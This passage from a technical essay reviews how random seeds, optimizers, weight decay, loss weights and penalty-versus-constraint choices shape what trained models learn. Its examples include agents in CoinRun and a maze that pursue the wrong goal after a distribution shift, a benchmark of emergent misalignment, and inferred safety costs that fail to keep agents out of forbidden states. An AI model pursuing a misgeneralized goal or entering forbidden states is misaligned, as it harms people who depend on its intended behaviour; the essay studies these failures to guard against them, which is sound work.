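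Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, varying only the random seed. They then gave each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most still navigated well. This seems to be because screens encode yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line equally well in training by using either channel. Agents that relied on green would then prefer the green line. In a later batch of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

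Language models vary in the same way. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then used a challenge set on which shortcuts fail. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, although the words are the same. When the subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. All the runs shared some shortcuts. When the first sentence was in the passive voice and the second wrongly reversed the roles, no copy scored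 above 4%.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up which found that the copies that relied on word overlap and those that used syntax lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space. This makes it less likely that the difference was noise around one solution.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* shows that underspecification also affects a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.45 with D = 4 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But in the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 12%. A fitting procedure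 given only the early data can return either pair, depending on where it starts.

The paper reports similar effects in large image classifiers. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, differed only in their random seeds and had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images, but only 0.3 points on images with altered brightness. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

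The paper distinguishes underspecification from cases in which a shortcut improves predictions on the training data. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so a classifier that uses the ink predicts better in training, and retraining it with new seeds would tend to reproduce the error. But an error can also recur across seeds when the training data don't favor it. In CoinRun, the two goals earned the same reward in training, yet the agents learned the same wrong one each time, presumably because the implicit bias of the network and training method favored it. Varying the seed can therefore reveal underspecification, but it can't rule it out.

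Larger models may vary less between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the next-word predictions of larger models with different seeds grow more alike late in training, while those of smaller models never do. But the models agreed less on rare words, and rare inputs matter most after a distribution shift.

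McCoy and colleagues had guessed that repeating BERT's pretraining as well would produce even more variation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this idea with 278 small language models pretrained on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups. The models' pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. For most models they examined, the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed.

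Yang and Park's next experiment shows that models with similar outputs can still respond differently to further training. They took two models that generalized badly and trained them to imitate the outputs of a good one. The two models' predictions moved closer to the good model's, but after fine-tuning they still did no better on the mixed questions. When Yang and Park instead trained them to copy the good model's internal activations, and continued this training during fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 27% and 28%.

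### How large a difference has to be

These results help us estimate how large a difference between a constrained and a penalized policy must be to suggest that the methods themselves differ. Suppose a researcher trains one policy with each method, matches their reward and cost in training, and finds that one scores 20 points higher after a shift. On BERT's subject-object swaps, the standard deviation between seeds was 17 points. If the policies varied that much, the difference between two single runs of the same method would have a standard deviation of 17 × √2, or about 24 points, so a 20-point gap would be weak evidence that one method is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need roughly 45 runs of each method. If the standard deviation were 2.4 points, one or two runs of each would be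 enough.

An average can also be misleading when half the runs learn one goal and half learn another, because it describes neither group. It is better to compare how many runs of each method learn each goal. Detecting rare failures takes far more runs, since an outlier that appears once in 500 runs has about a 2% chance of appearing in a batch of ten.

Starting both methods from the same pretrained model removes one source of variation, but Yang and Park's results suggest that the answer might hold only for that model, so a convincing study would repeat the comparison on several. Choosing the best seed afterwards isn't a reliable substitute. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a network's answers provably survive small changes to the input. Seeds that did well on one test set of handwritten digits also did well on another (correlations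 of at least 96.6%), but the correlation fell as low as 31.1% on a dataset called Mars Frost.

Few studies have the resources to do all this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment (broad bad behavior after narrow fine-tuning), covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one fine-tuning seed for each. Its error estimates therefore leave out much of the variation between runs, a limitation stated in the paper.

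### Harms that never occur in training

More seeds don't help if the harm never comes up in training. Suppose the designer of CoinRun adds a cost of 1 for passing the coin without taking it. In the original training levels the coin is up against the end wall, so no policy can pass it and the cost is always zero. The gradient of the penalized objective is the gradient of the reward R minus λ times the gradient of the cost C. Because C is zero whatever the agent does, its gradient is also zero, and setting λ to 1,000 has the same effect as setting it to 1.

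A constraint does no better than a penalty, because the policy already meets any limit of zero or more. A Lagrangian method that starts its multiplier at zero leaves it there, and a positive multiplier would have no effect because the gradient it multiplies is zero. Both methods therefore reduce to ordinary training on reward. With the same seed and otherwise identical code, they would produce the same network, which would be just as likely to run past the coin once the coin moved.

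*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general lemma about such cases. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge sharply in some other situation. If all we know about a training procedure is that it returns a capable agent that behaves optimally in training, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal in that other situation. The lemma shows that this can happen but not how often, which depends on the procedure's implicit bias.

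The argument covers only harms that never occur in training. If an agent causes harm early on and then learns to avoid it, the penalty or constraint could affect what it learned. When a harm is present but rare, the two methods can have different effects. Suppose 2% of training levels have a moved coin and the agent skips it in half of them, for an expected cost of 0.01. A limit of 0.05 is already met and has no effect, while any positive penalty still slightly discourages skipping. If every level has a moved coin after deployment and the agent keeps skipping half of them, the cost rises to 0.5, ten times the limit. A designer who wants the limit to matter in such levels could apply it to them separately, so that the other 98% don't lower the average.

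All of this requires either someone to think of the harm and stage it in training, or an adversary that can generate it. Where neither is possible, a shield may still block the harm, but only if it can recognize a situation that the policy never encountered in training.

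## Weight decay, L2 penalties and norm limits: how the optimizer changes the solution

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, as both goals did in CoinRun, which one training finds depends on the training procedure's implicit bias. Researchers have worked out exactly what this bias is for simple models. The *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, affects both this bias and what a penalty on the weights does.

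Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. They assumed that some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, which implies that infinitely many do. With the standard logistic loss, gradient descent never reaches a minimum, because scaling up a correct set of weights always lowers the loss. Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of the weights still converges to the one whose boundary has the largest *margin*, the distance to the nearest training example. The loss on a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as its total moves away from zero, so late in training almost all the remaining gradient comes from the examples nearest the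 boundary. The direction converges slowly, with its distance from the max-margin direction typically shrinking like 1/log t after t steps, while the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t.

Other optimizers have other biases. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar et al., 2018) proved that a family of them maximizes the margin, but with distance measured differently for each. Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 2), which should get a positive score. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (1, 2), while an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient moves both weights equally, in the direction (1, 1). Both can bring the training loss as close to zero as we like. But on the new input (3, −2), the first weights give a negative score (3 − 4) and the second a positive one (3 − 2). For AdaGrad, which scales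 each weight's steps by its past gradients, the paper found that the final direction can even depend on the starting point and the step size.

### The same penalty under gradient descent and under Adam

An L2 penalty adds (c/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. *Weight decay* instead shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight w, η for the learning rate (the step size), and γ for the decay coefficient. Under plain gradient descent the two updates are:

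- L2 penalty: w ← w − η(g + cw)
- weight decay: w ← w − ηg − ηγw

With c = γ the two methods are identical. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that this equivalence already fails with momentum, where the optimizer follows a running average of gradients, because the average includes the penalty's gradient but not the decay. The two methods then follow different paths, but at a constant learning rate they can still converge to the same weights if the designer rescales one coefficient.

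Adam, a very widely used optimizer, breaks the equivalence more thoroughly. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and it divides one by the square root of the other. Leaving out small corrections, the updates become:

- Adam with an L2 penalty: w ← w − η m/√v, where m and v are averages of g + cw and of its square
- Adam with weight decay (*AdamW*): w ← w − η m/√v − ηγw, where m and v are averages of g and of its square

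Suppose one weight's gradients are typically around 10, another's are around 0.1, and the L2 penalty's gradient is small by comparison. Adam divides the penalty's gradient by about 10 for the first weight and by about 0.1 for the second, so relative to each weight's size, it shrinks the second 100 times as fast. AdamW shrinks both at the same relative rate.

In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW and proved that no L2 coefficient c reproduces weight decay when an optimizer scales the gradient differently for different weights. If the scaling factors stayed constant, weight decay would match a penalty that falls more heavily on weights with larger gradients, but Adam changes the factors at every step.

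They then compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, training for 1,800 passes through the data with 12 strengths of L2 penalty and seven of weight decay. AdamW's test error was 15% lower in relative terms. In a shorter experiment, Adam's best results with an L2 penalty were only about as good as its results without one. AdamW often reached a lower training loss, which could have explained its advantage, but it also did better on test images when the training losses were similar. The two methods therefore behaved differently on new inputs despite similar training results, but those inputs came from the same distribution as the training data, and both methods used a fixed coefficient.

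The reason for AdamW's advantage is still uncertain. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) proposes that weight decay makes the weights in different parts of a network change direction at similar rates, whereas under the L2 penalty those rates depend on the size of the gradients.

### AdamW as a limit on the largest weight

AdamW looks like a penalty method with coefficient γ, but it behaves more like a constraint. To see why, suppose that Adam's step m/√v were exactly the sign of the gradient, s = +1 or −1. The AdamW update would then be

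w ← w − ηs − ηγw = (1 − ηγ)w + ηγ(−s/γ).

Each step moves the weight a fraction ηγ of the way toward either 1/γ or −1/γ, so a weight that starts between these two values stays between them. If training converges, either the weight has reached one of these values or its gradient is zero. This procedure is Frank–Wolfe, a standard method for minimizing a function under a constraint.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, extend the argument to AdamW itself. They prove that if AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for minimizing the original loss while keeping every weight between −1/γ and 1/γ. If the loss is convex, that point is the constrained minimum. The proof assumes that the optimizer computes each gradient on the full training set, that the learning rates never increase but sum to infinity, and that AdamW averages squared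 gradients over at least as long a period as it averages gradients.

We can give the two methods the same optimum for a single weight, as with the vehicle. Let the loss be (w − 3)²/2. An L2 penalty with c = 0.5 gives w = 3/1.5 = 2. AdamW with γ = 0.5 has a limit of 2 and also gives w = 2. We then change the loss, keep both coefficients and train again.

| Loss | L2 penalty, c = 0.5 | AdamW, γ = 0.5 |
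|---|---|---|
| (w − 3)²/2 | 2 | 2 |
| (w − 5)²/2 | 3.33 | 2 |
| (w − 1)²/2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 × (w − 3)²/2 | 2.86 | 2 |

The second and third rows follow the same pattern as the speed limit and the penalty on speed. In the last row, multiplying the loss by 10 weakens the L2 penalty relative to the loss. It doesn't change AdamW's solution, because Adam divides out the scale of the gradient.

Xie and Li tested the theorem by training a small two-layer language model with γ = 1 and γ = 2. The largest weight approached the predicted limits of 1 and 0.5 under several settings of Adam's averages, even when each step used only half the training set. With Adam's default settings it exceeded the limits, because the learning rate was too high for such slow averaging of the squared gradients. They also expect very noisy gradients to keep the weights from reaching the limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to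 Agentic AI* (2026) gives γ = 0.1 as typical for language models, which corresponds to a limit of 10 on each weight. If a model's weights stay far below 10, the limit is slack, and decay matters because it changes the path of training and interacts with noise, neither of which the theorem describes.

### Limits on whole weight matrices

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes each update equally strong in every direction it acts on. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that Muon with weight decay also solves a constrained problem, with the limit of 1/γ applied to the matrix's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. A matrix that starts above the limit approaches it exponentially fast, and one within the limit stays there. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes a related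 result by Sfyraki and Wang, who showed that Muon with weight decay is a form of Frank–Wolfe.

The same coefficient can therefore impose quite different limits. With γ = 1, AdamW's limit allows a 100-by-100 matrix in which every entry is 0.5, since no entry exceeds 1, but the matrix's spectral norm is 50, far above Muon's limit.

How much the choice of optimizer matters varies widely between experiments. In *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026), Muon and gradient descent with momentum reached nearly the same training loss and test accuracy (about 91.5%) on CIFAR-10. On a language model with 1.34 billion parameters, validation loss was 3.22 with Muon and 6.22 with the other optimizer, but the training losses were also far apart, so the gap was mainly due to how well each method optimized. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) also found higher validation accuracy for Muon (94% against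 92%), but similar gaps between training and validation performance for all the optimizers it tested.

Fewer studies look at shifted data. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) took a language model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon, and traced a path of intermediate models between them. On the training distribution, the intermediate models had slightly higher loss than a weighted average of the two endpoints' losses. On other text, they had lower loss than that average. This shows that models with similar training-domain losses can differ on new text, though it doesn't show that the intermediate models beat both endpoints. Results are mixed when the shift consists of small alterations designed to fool an image classifier. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trained networks on such inputs and found a Muon variant consistently stronger than AdamW on CIFAR-10,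 while plain gradient descent did best on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

Franke, Koehler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization*, come closer to comparing a penalty with a constraint on the same quantity. Their method limits the squared L2 norm of each weight matrix and gives each matrix its own multiplier. They note that if the limit equals the norm of an L2-penalized solution, that solution is also a candidate for the constrained problem, but their experiments don't choose limits this way. They set each limit early in training, in one version when the growth of the matrix's norm begins to slow.

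On GPT-2, an early language model, this version lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 0.2 to 0.3 compared with AdamW, and the smaller GPT-2 needed two-thirds of the training budget to reach the same score. Franke and colleagues observe that the two methods can end at similar norms by different paths, since weight decay lets the norm rise well above its final value during training. When they fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a larger language model, on medical questions, the constrained method at some learning rates also reduced the loss of performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 3%. Other gains were tiny. For an image model fine-tuned on ImageNet, the best accuracy was 75.52% with the constrained method and 75.39% without it.

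These gains are hard to credit to constraints as such. The constrained runs had a separate limit for each matrix, while the other runs used one decay coefficient for the whole network. And if Xie and Li are right, AdamW was also imposing a limit, but on the largest weight instead of the L2 norm.

### A multiplier that has fallen to zero can still matter

The path of training can affect the solution even when two runs end with the same multiplier. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training input is (1, 1), with a target of 1. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. The designer also requires w₁ ≤ 0.5. Many perfect fits satisfy this limit, so its multiplier λ* is zero.

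Suppose both weights start at zero and are trained by gradient descent on the squared error. If the multiplier stays fixed at λ* = 0, both weights always receive the same gradient, and training ends at (0.5, 0.5). Suppose instead that a Lagrangian method starts the multiplier above zero. The multiplier decays to zero because w₁ is under its limit, but until then it pushes w₁ down. If these pushes total 0.4, w₁ ends 0.4 below w₂, because the squared-error gradient still moves both weights equally. Training then ends at (0.3, 0.7), the only perfect fit with that gap.

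Both runs end with zero loss, a satisfied limit and a multiplier of zero. Both models output 1 on the training input, but on the new input (1, −1) the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −0.4. More training on the same data won't remove this difference, because the gradient is zero at both solutions.

Gunasekar and colleagues' analysis explains the result. On a squared loss, gradient descent for a linear model ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point, and a total push of 0.4 has the same effect as starting from (−0.4, 0). The gap doesn't require a constraint, since a penalty on w₁ phased out at the same pace would leave the same gap. A Lagrangian method whose multiplier started at zero would instead end at (0.5, 0.5).

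In *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025) prove more generally that, in certain models, a penalty's effect on the final solution depends on its total strength over training and persists after the penalty ends. In some models whose effective parameters are products of weights, a period of weight decay acts like a smaller initialization, which favors solutions with most parameters near zero. They also trained an image model on ImageNet for 300 epochs and turned off weight decay halfway. Its validation accuracy was up to about one percentage point higher than with constant decay at similar sparsity. This experiment tests continued training without the penalty, but it has no constrained run for comparison and the data never changed.

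A small permanent L2 penalty on both weights would remove the gap in the example, because the problem would then have a single optimum, with equal weights. With a logistic loss, the gap remains, but its effect fades as both weights keep growing. Suppose the model has to give (1, 1) a positive score, and early pushes again leave w₁ 0.4 below w₂. The score on the new input (1, −0.9) is negative until the weights add up to 7.6, when the training loss is about 0.0005, and positive after that. Without the early pushes, it would have been positive from the start.

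### When loss weights fade

The same growth can cancel a *loss weight*, a factor by which the designer multiplies the loss on some training examples. Like a fixed penalty coefficient, a loss weight determines how much one kind of error counts relative to another. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with loss weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the loss weights strongly affected how many images the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the loss weights no longer had a clear effect on that number.

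The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label. Among networks with the same loss weights and different random seeds, the figure was 78%. On images from eight classes that the networks had never seen, such as ships, the figures were 74% and 71%. (The figures for different weights come from majority votes over nine seeds, which smooth out some of the noise, so the two kinds of agreement aren't strictly comparable.)

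A classifier with one input x and the score wx + b shows why this happens. Suppose there is a positive example at x = 1 with loss weight 256 and a negative one at x = −1 with loss weight 1. With an exponential loss, the best b for any given w is half the logarithm of 256, or about 2.77, so the score is zero at x = −2.77/w. When w is 5, this boundary is at −0.55, just over halfway from the midpoint to the negative example. When w is 20, it is at −0.14, and as w keeps growing it approaches the midpoint, where it would be with equal loss weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect based on implicit bias and margins.

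Anything that stops this growth can preserve the effect, including ending training early. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme loss weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. An L2 penalty also restored some of the effect, because it keeps the network's weights from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and doesn't penalize large weights, did not restore the effect. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, restored some of it for reasons that are less clear. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) describes research in which larger models responded less to loss weights than smaller ones, and in which changing the form of the loss function brought the effect back.

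If a designer relies on an L2 penalty for this, how much the loss weights matter depends on the penalty's strength. With the same loss weights in the one-input example, the boundary is at −0.55 if the penalty stops w at 5 and at −0.14 if it stops w at 20. Byrd and Lipton object that nobody knows how to choose the L2 coefficient to get the intended weighting. Removing training examples from one class had a lasting effect on the networks' predictions, and loss weights did not correct for it.

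These results would apply to a penalty on harm only if the system could eventually reach its best task performance while causing no harm. When a network can label every cat and every dog correctly, there is no trade-off left for the loss weights to determine. The vehicle, by contrast, loses reward for every unit it slows below 10, so the penalty on speed keeps its effect however long training lasts.

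## Carrying an inferred penalty or an inferred constraint into a new environment

So far the designer has known what to limit and has only had to choose between a penalty and a constraint. But often nobody has written the rule down, and a learner has to infer it from the behavior of an expert who follows it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to a goal, but in the real world a lion lives on it. The simulator rewards speed and contains no lion. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge, and a learner that sees the detour can infer that something is wrong with the lower one.

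The learner can store this knowledge as a *reward correction*, an amount added to the reward for stepping onto the lower bridge (here negative, so a penalty). It can instead store a cost function and a limit on total cost. Either can make the expert's route optimal in the source environment, where the learner watched the expert. The designer then uses the correction or the cost function to train a new policy in a target environment with different rewards or dynamics. This is a re-optimization test, like reusing the vehicle's old coefficient or speed limit in a changed environment.

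### Two explanations of the same detour

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. Both assume that the learner knows the ordinary reward r and can see what the expert does. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (the constraint method) searches for a cost function c under which the expert is optimal among policies that keep c within its limit. This involves three nested problems: finding the cost, finding the multiplier λ for that cost, and finding the best policy given both. *Inverse reward correction* (the correction method) merges the cost and the multiplier into a single term Δ, which plays the role of −λc. It searches for a Δ that makes the expert optimal for the reward r + Δ with no constraint.

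Many corrections and many costs will fit the same expert, so Yue and colleagues describe the whole set of each. Write Q(s, a) for the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the expert afterwards, and V(s) for the total from following the expert straight away. Rewards t steps ahead count only γᵗ as much as immediate ones, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1. A correction is feasible if, with r + Δ as the reward:

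- Q = V for every action the expert takes
- Q ≤ V for every action the expert never takes

So the correction has to be large enough that no other action looks better than the expert's. The conditions for a cost depend on the uncorrected reward as well. With Q_c and V_c as the corresponding totals of future cost, a cost is feasible if:

- Q_c = V_c for every action the expert takes
- Q_c > V_c for every action that would earn more reward than the expert's but that the expert never takes
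- Q_c ≤ V_c for every action that would earn no more reward and that the expert never takes

The reasoning behind the middle condition is that an optimal expert would have taken the more rewarding action if the limit had allowed it. (Yue and colleagues assume either a *hard* constraint, with a limit of zero, or a *soft* one, with a positive limit, and an expert who never randomizes.)

The last condition leaves a gap in places the expert had no reason to go. Suppose a second lion is in one such corner. Under a hard constraint the expert's total cost is zero, so stepping into that corner must have a cost of zero too. The learner has no evidence about the corner, much as the CoinRun agents had no evidence about a coin in the middle of the level. A feasible correction doesn't have to penalize the corner either.

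According to the proven bounds, the correction method needs less data. Yue and colleagues assume a simulator that, for any state and action, returns a next state and an example of what the expert would do. Estimating the set of feasible corrections to within ε takes a number of samples that grows at most like 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). For the set of feasible costs, the bound grows like 1/((1 − γ)⁶ε²), which is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or about 11 when γ is 0.7 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The extra samples are used to estimate which actions would have earned more than the expert's, since only those need a cost. Both results are upper bounds with different constants, so they don't prove that the constraint method always needs this much more data.

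### A correction that a larger reward can outweigh

Yue and colleagues show how a correction can fail with a choice between two paths. In the source, a path through an unsafe state earns 2 and a safe path earns 1, and the expert takes the safe one. The learner infers a correction of −1 − β for the unsafe state, where β is a small positive number. In the target the paths earn 2 + β and 1 − β. With β = 0.1 the numbers are:

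| Environment | Unsafe path | Safe path | Unsafe path with correction of −1.1 | Choice under the correction | Choice under a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | safe | safe |
| Target | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | unsafe | safe |

The unsafe path's advantage grew from 1 to 1.2, so the correction of 1.1 no longer cancels it. A hard constraint forbids the unsafe state however much reward it gives.

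A version on a small grid adds discounting and a change in the dynamics. The goal is worth 10, γ is 0.7, and a correction of −3 applies to one forbidden cell. From the square before that cell, entering it is worth −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9 and going around it is worth 2.401, so the agent goes around. In the target environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves are unreliable. Entering the cell is now worth −3 + 0.7 × 14 = 6.8 and going around is worth 4.046, so the agent enters the forbidden cell.

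Their Theorem 5.3 gives the general condition. Let P be the source dynamics and π the source expert's policy, both as matrices, and set Y = I − γPπ. Let primes mark the same things in the target. For a fixed correction, the action values in the target are Q′ = Q + D, where

D = (Y′)⁻¹[(r′ − r) + (Y − Y′)Q].

The correction fails if, in some state, a forbidden action gains enough more than every other action from the move to the new environment to overcome its disadvantage in the source. This happens when D(s, forbidden) − D(s, a) exceeds Q(s, a) − Q(s, forbidden) for every other action a. On the grid, going up started 0.501 behind going around, but it gained 4.9 while going around gained 1.645. The difference in gains, 3.255, is larger than the initial gap.

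For the constraint method, Yue and colleagues prove a guarantee under a hard constraint. Let G be the set of state-action pairs that break the constraint and would earn more than the expert's action in both environments. By their Lemma 5.2, any feasible inferred cost keeps the new policy out of G. The second lion's corner is outside G, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the target environment puts a reward there.

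Whether the correction fails also depends on which feasible correction the learner picked. In the two-path example, any correction below −1 explains the expert's behavior, and −1.3 would have kept the agent safe in the target. When the constraint's limit is zero, any sufficiently large penalty works. If a designer knows that no reward will exceed 15 and γ is 0.7, then no future return can exceed 15/0.3 = 50, so a penalty above 50 for entering the forbidden cell outweighs any possible gain. But the learner can't infer the need for such a large penalty from the expert's behavior in the source, which only shows that the penalty is at least 1.

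Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* offers an economic analogy. It approximates the advantage of a price over a quantity as σ²(C″ − |B″|)/(2C″²), where σ² is the variance of the planner's uncertainty about marginal cost, C″ is the slope of marginal cost and |B″| is how steeply marginal benefit falls. The price is therefore better only if C″ exceeds |B″|. If we treat avoided harm as the benefit and lost reward as the cost, a hard constraint is an extreme case. A single visit to the lion is unacceptable, so the benefit curve is almost vertical at zero visits, and the quantity is better. The analogy is loose because Weitzman's planner knows roughly how harm varies with quantity, while the learner here has to infer the rule from one expert.

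### Gridworlds and a running robot

Yue and colleagues tested both methods on four seven-by-seven gridworlds, in which an agent had to reach a goal without entering forbidden cells. The goal was worth 1 in the source environments and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the targets, and the agent moved at random 5% of the time in the source and 10% in the targets. The correction method reached the expert's reward and cost sooner in the source environments. In the targets, policies trained with the old corrections entered forbidden cells, while those trained with the inferred costs converged to zero cost and the expert's reward.

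A penalty fitted to a reward of 1 unsurprisingly fails when the reward is 15, because the corrections inferred in the source environment were small, about half a point at most. A test with a soft constraint is more informative because it changed only the goal's reward, in small steps. With discounted cost limited to 0.015, the correction kept the policy within the limit when the goal was worth 1, 1.2 or 1.4, but not when it was worth 1.6, 1.8 or 2. The inferred cost kept the policy within the limit at all six values. In this gridworld, then, the correction stopped working once the goal's reward had risen by somewhere between 40% and 60%.

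Another experiment used Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, with the region behind x = −3 off limits. The target multiplied all rewards by 1.1 and added random noise to the robot's observations. Both methods learned from recorded demonstrations, with three random seeds each. In the source, the correction method again reduced the violation rate (the share of episodes with at least one violation) to zero faster. In the target, its corrections no longer prevented violations, and the inferred costs did better. Multiplying the reward by 1.1 while keeping the correction the same is equivalent to cutting the correction by 9%. This may be enough to explain the result, but the added noise could also have contributed.

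All of these experiments trained new policies in the target environment, and none ran the source policies there unchanged, so they don't show that frozen policies would behave differently. The two methods also inferred different functions and used them differently, so the experiments don't separate the effects of those two differences. A cleaner comparison would take a single inferred cost and its multiplier, train one target policy with their product as a fixed penalty, and train another with the cost as a constraint.

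### Inferring a penalty and reusing it as a constraint

The distinction between inferring a rule and using it is central to the case for the simpler, two-level method. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that the three-level and two-level problems have the same optimal value if the class of possible cost functions is a *convex cone*, so that whenever it contains a cost c, it also contains every nonnegative multiple of c. The two-level problem is the three-level one with λ fixed at 1, so it can't do better. It can't do worse either, because if a cost c and multiplier λ solve the three-level problem, the class also contains the cost λc.

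Hugessen and colleagues then compared the methods on five simulated robots, most of which had a forbidden range of positions. Their basic version had fewer violations than an established constraint method on nearly every summary statistic. A version with three further changes also earned significantly more reward before the first violation. They don't conclude that the simpler method is always better. Results varied a lot between runs, and the two methods used different algorithms to train the policy. When they rebuilt the constraint method with their own algorithm, it performed poorly.

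All of these tests took place in the source environment, so they don't contradict Yue and colleagues' results on transfer. Hugessen and colleagues discuss transfer and point out that although their method learns the function as a penalty, a designer can use it as a constraint in the new environment, with a new multiplier. They conclude that nothing is lost. This works in the two-path example. Turning the correction of −1.1 into a cost of 1.1 with a limit of zero forbids the unsafe path, however much reward it offers. It can also work for a soft limit, if the learner uses the expert's total penalty as the limit. For example, if the learner inferred a penalty of 6 per unit of speed from a vehicle driving at 4, the expert's total would be 24, and the constraint 6x ≤ 24 would recover the original speed limit.

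I think this answers the claim that a designer has to infer a constraint to transfer one, but it requires the inferred function to penalize the right things. A correction could also explain the expert's detour by adding a bonus of 1.1 to the safe path, and that bonus wouldn't become a useful constraint. Hugessen and colleagues discourage such solutions by steering the function toward positive costs and penalizing any cost it assigns to states in the expert's demonstrations.

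In an earlier related experiment, Anwar and colleagues learned constraints from the four-legged robot Ant, which had to stay out of the region behind x = −3, and reused them for two other agents: a simple point-shaped robot with a different task, and an Ant with two disabled legs. One of their baselines learned a function that was added to the reward, and it did as well as the constraint method in the original environment. They then used both learned functions as constraints for the new agents. With the constraint method's function, the new agents matched the expert. With the baseline's function, they committed no violations but earned less than agents trained without a constraint, even though the unconstrained agents' episodes ended when they committed a violation. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the baseline's function was too restrictive.

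So a function learned as a correction was too weak when Yue and colleagues kept it as a penalty, and too strict when Anwar and colleagues used it as a constraint. Hugessen and colleagues' method is newer than the baseline and might transfer better, but they haven't tested it in a new environment.

### When the limit itself changes

A related problem arises when the learner knows the cost and the limit but not the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an entropy bonus gives the constrained problem and the matching penalized problem the same optimum. The learner could therefore ignore the constraint and infer the penalized reward, r minus λ* times the cost. They warn that this reward may not carry over to new dynamics or limits.

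In their smallest example, an expert chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, with an entropy bonus of weight 1, and may choose the better one at most 75% of the time. The expert chooses it exactly 75% of the time. A learner that ignores the limit infers that the rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. This is 0.90 less than the true difference because the learner has mistaken the constraint's multiplier for part of the reward. Without the limit, the expert chooses the better action 88% of the time, but a policy trained on the inferred reward still chooses it 75% of the time, because that reward still has the multiplier subtracted from it.

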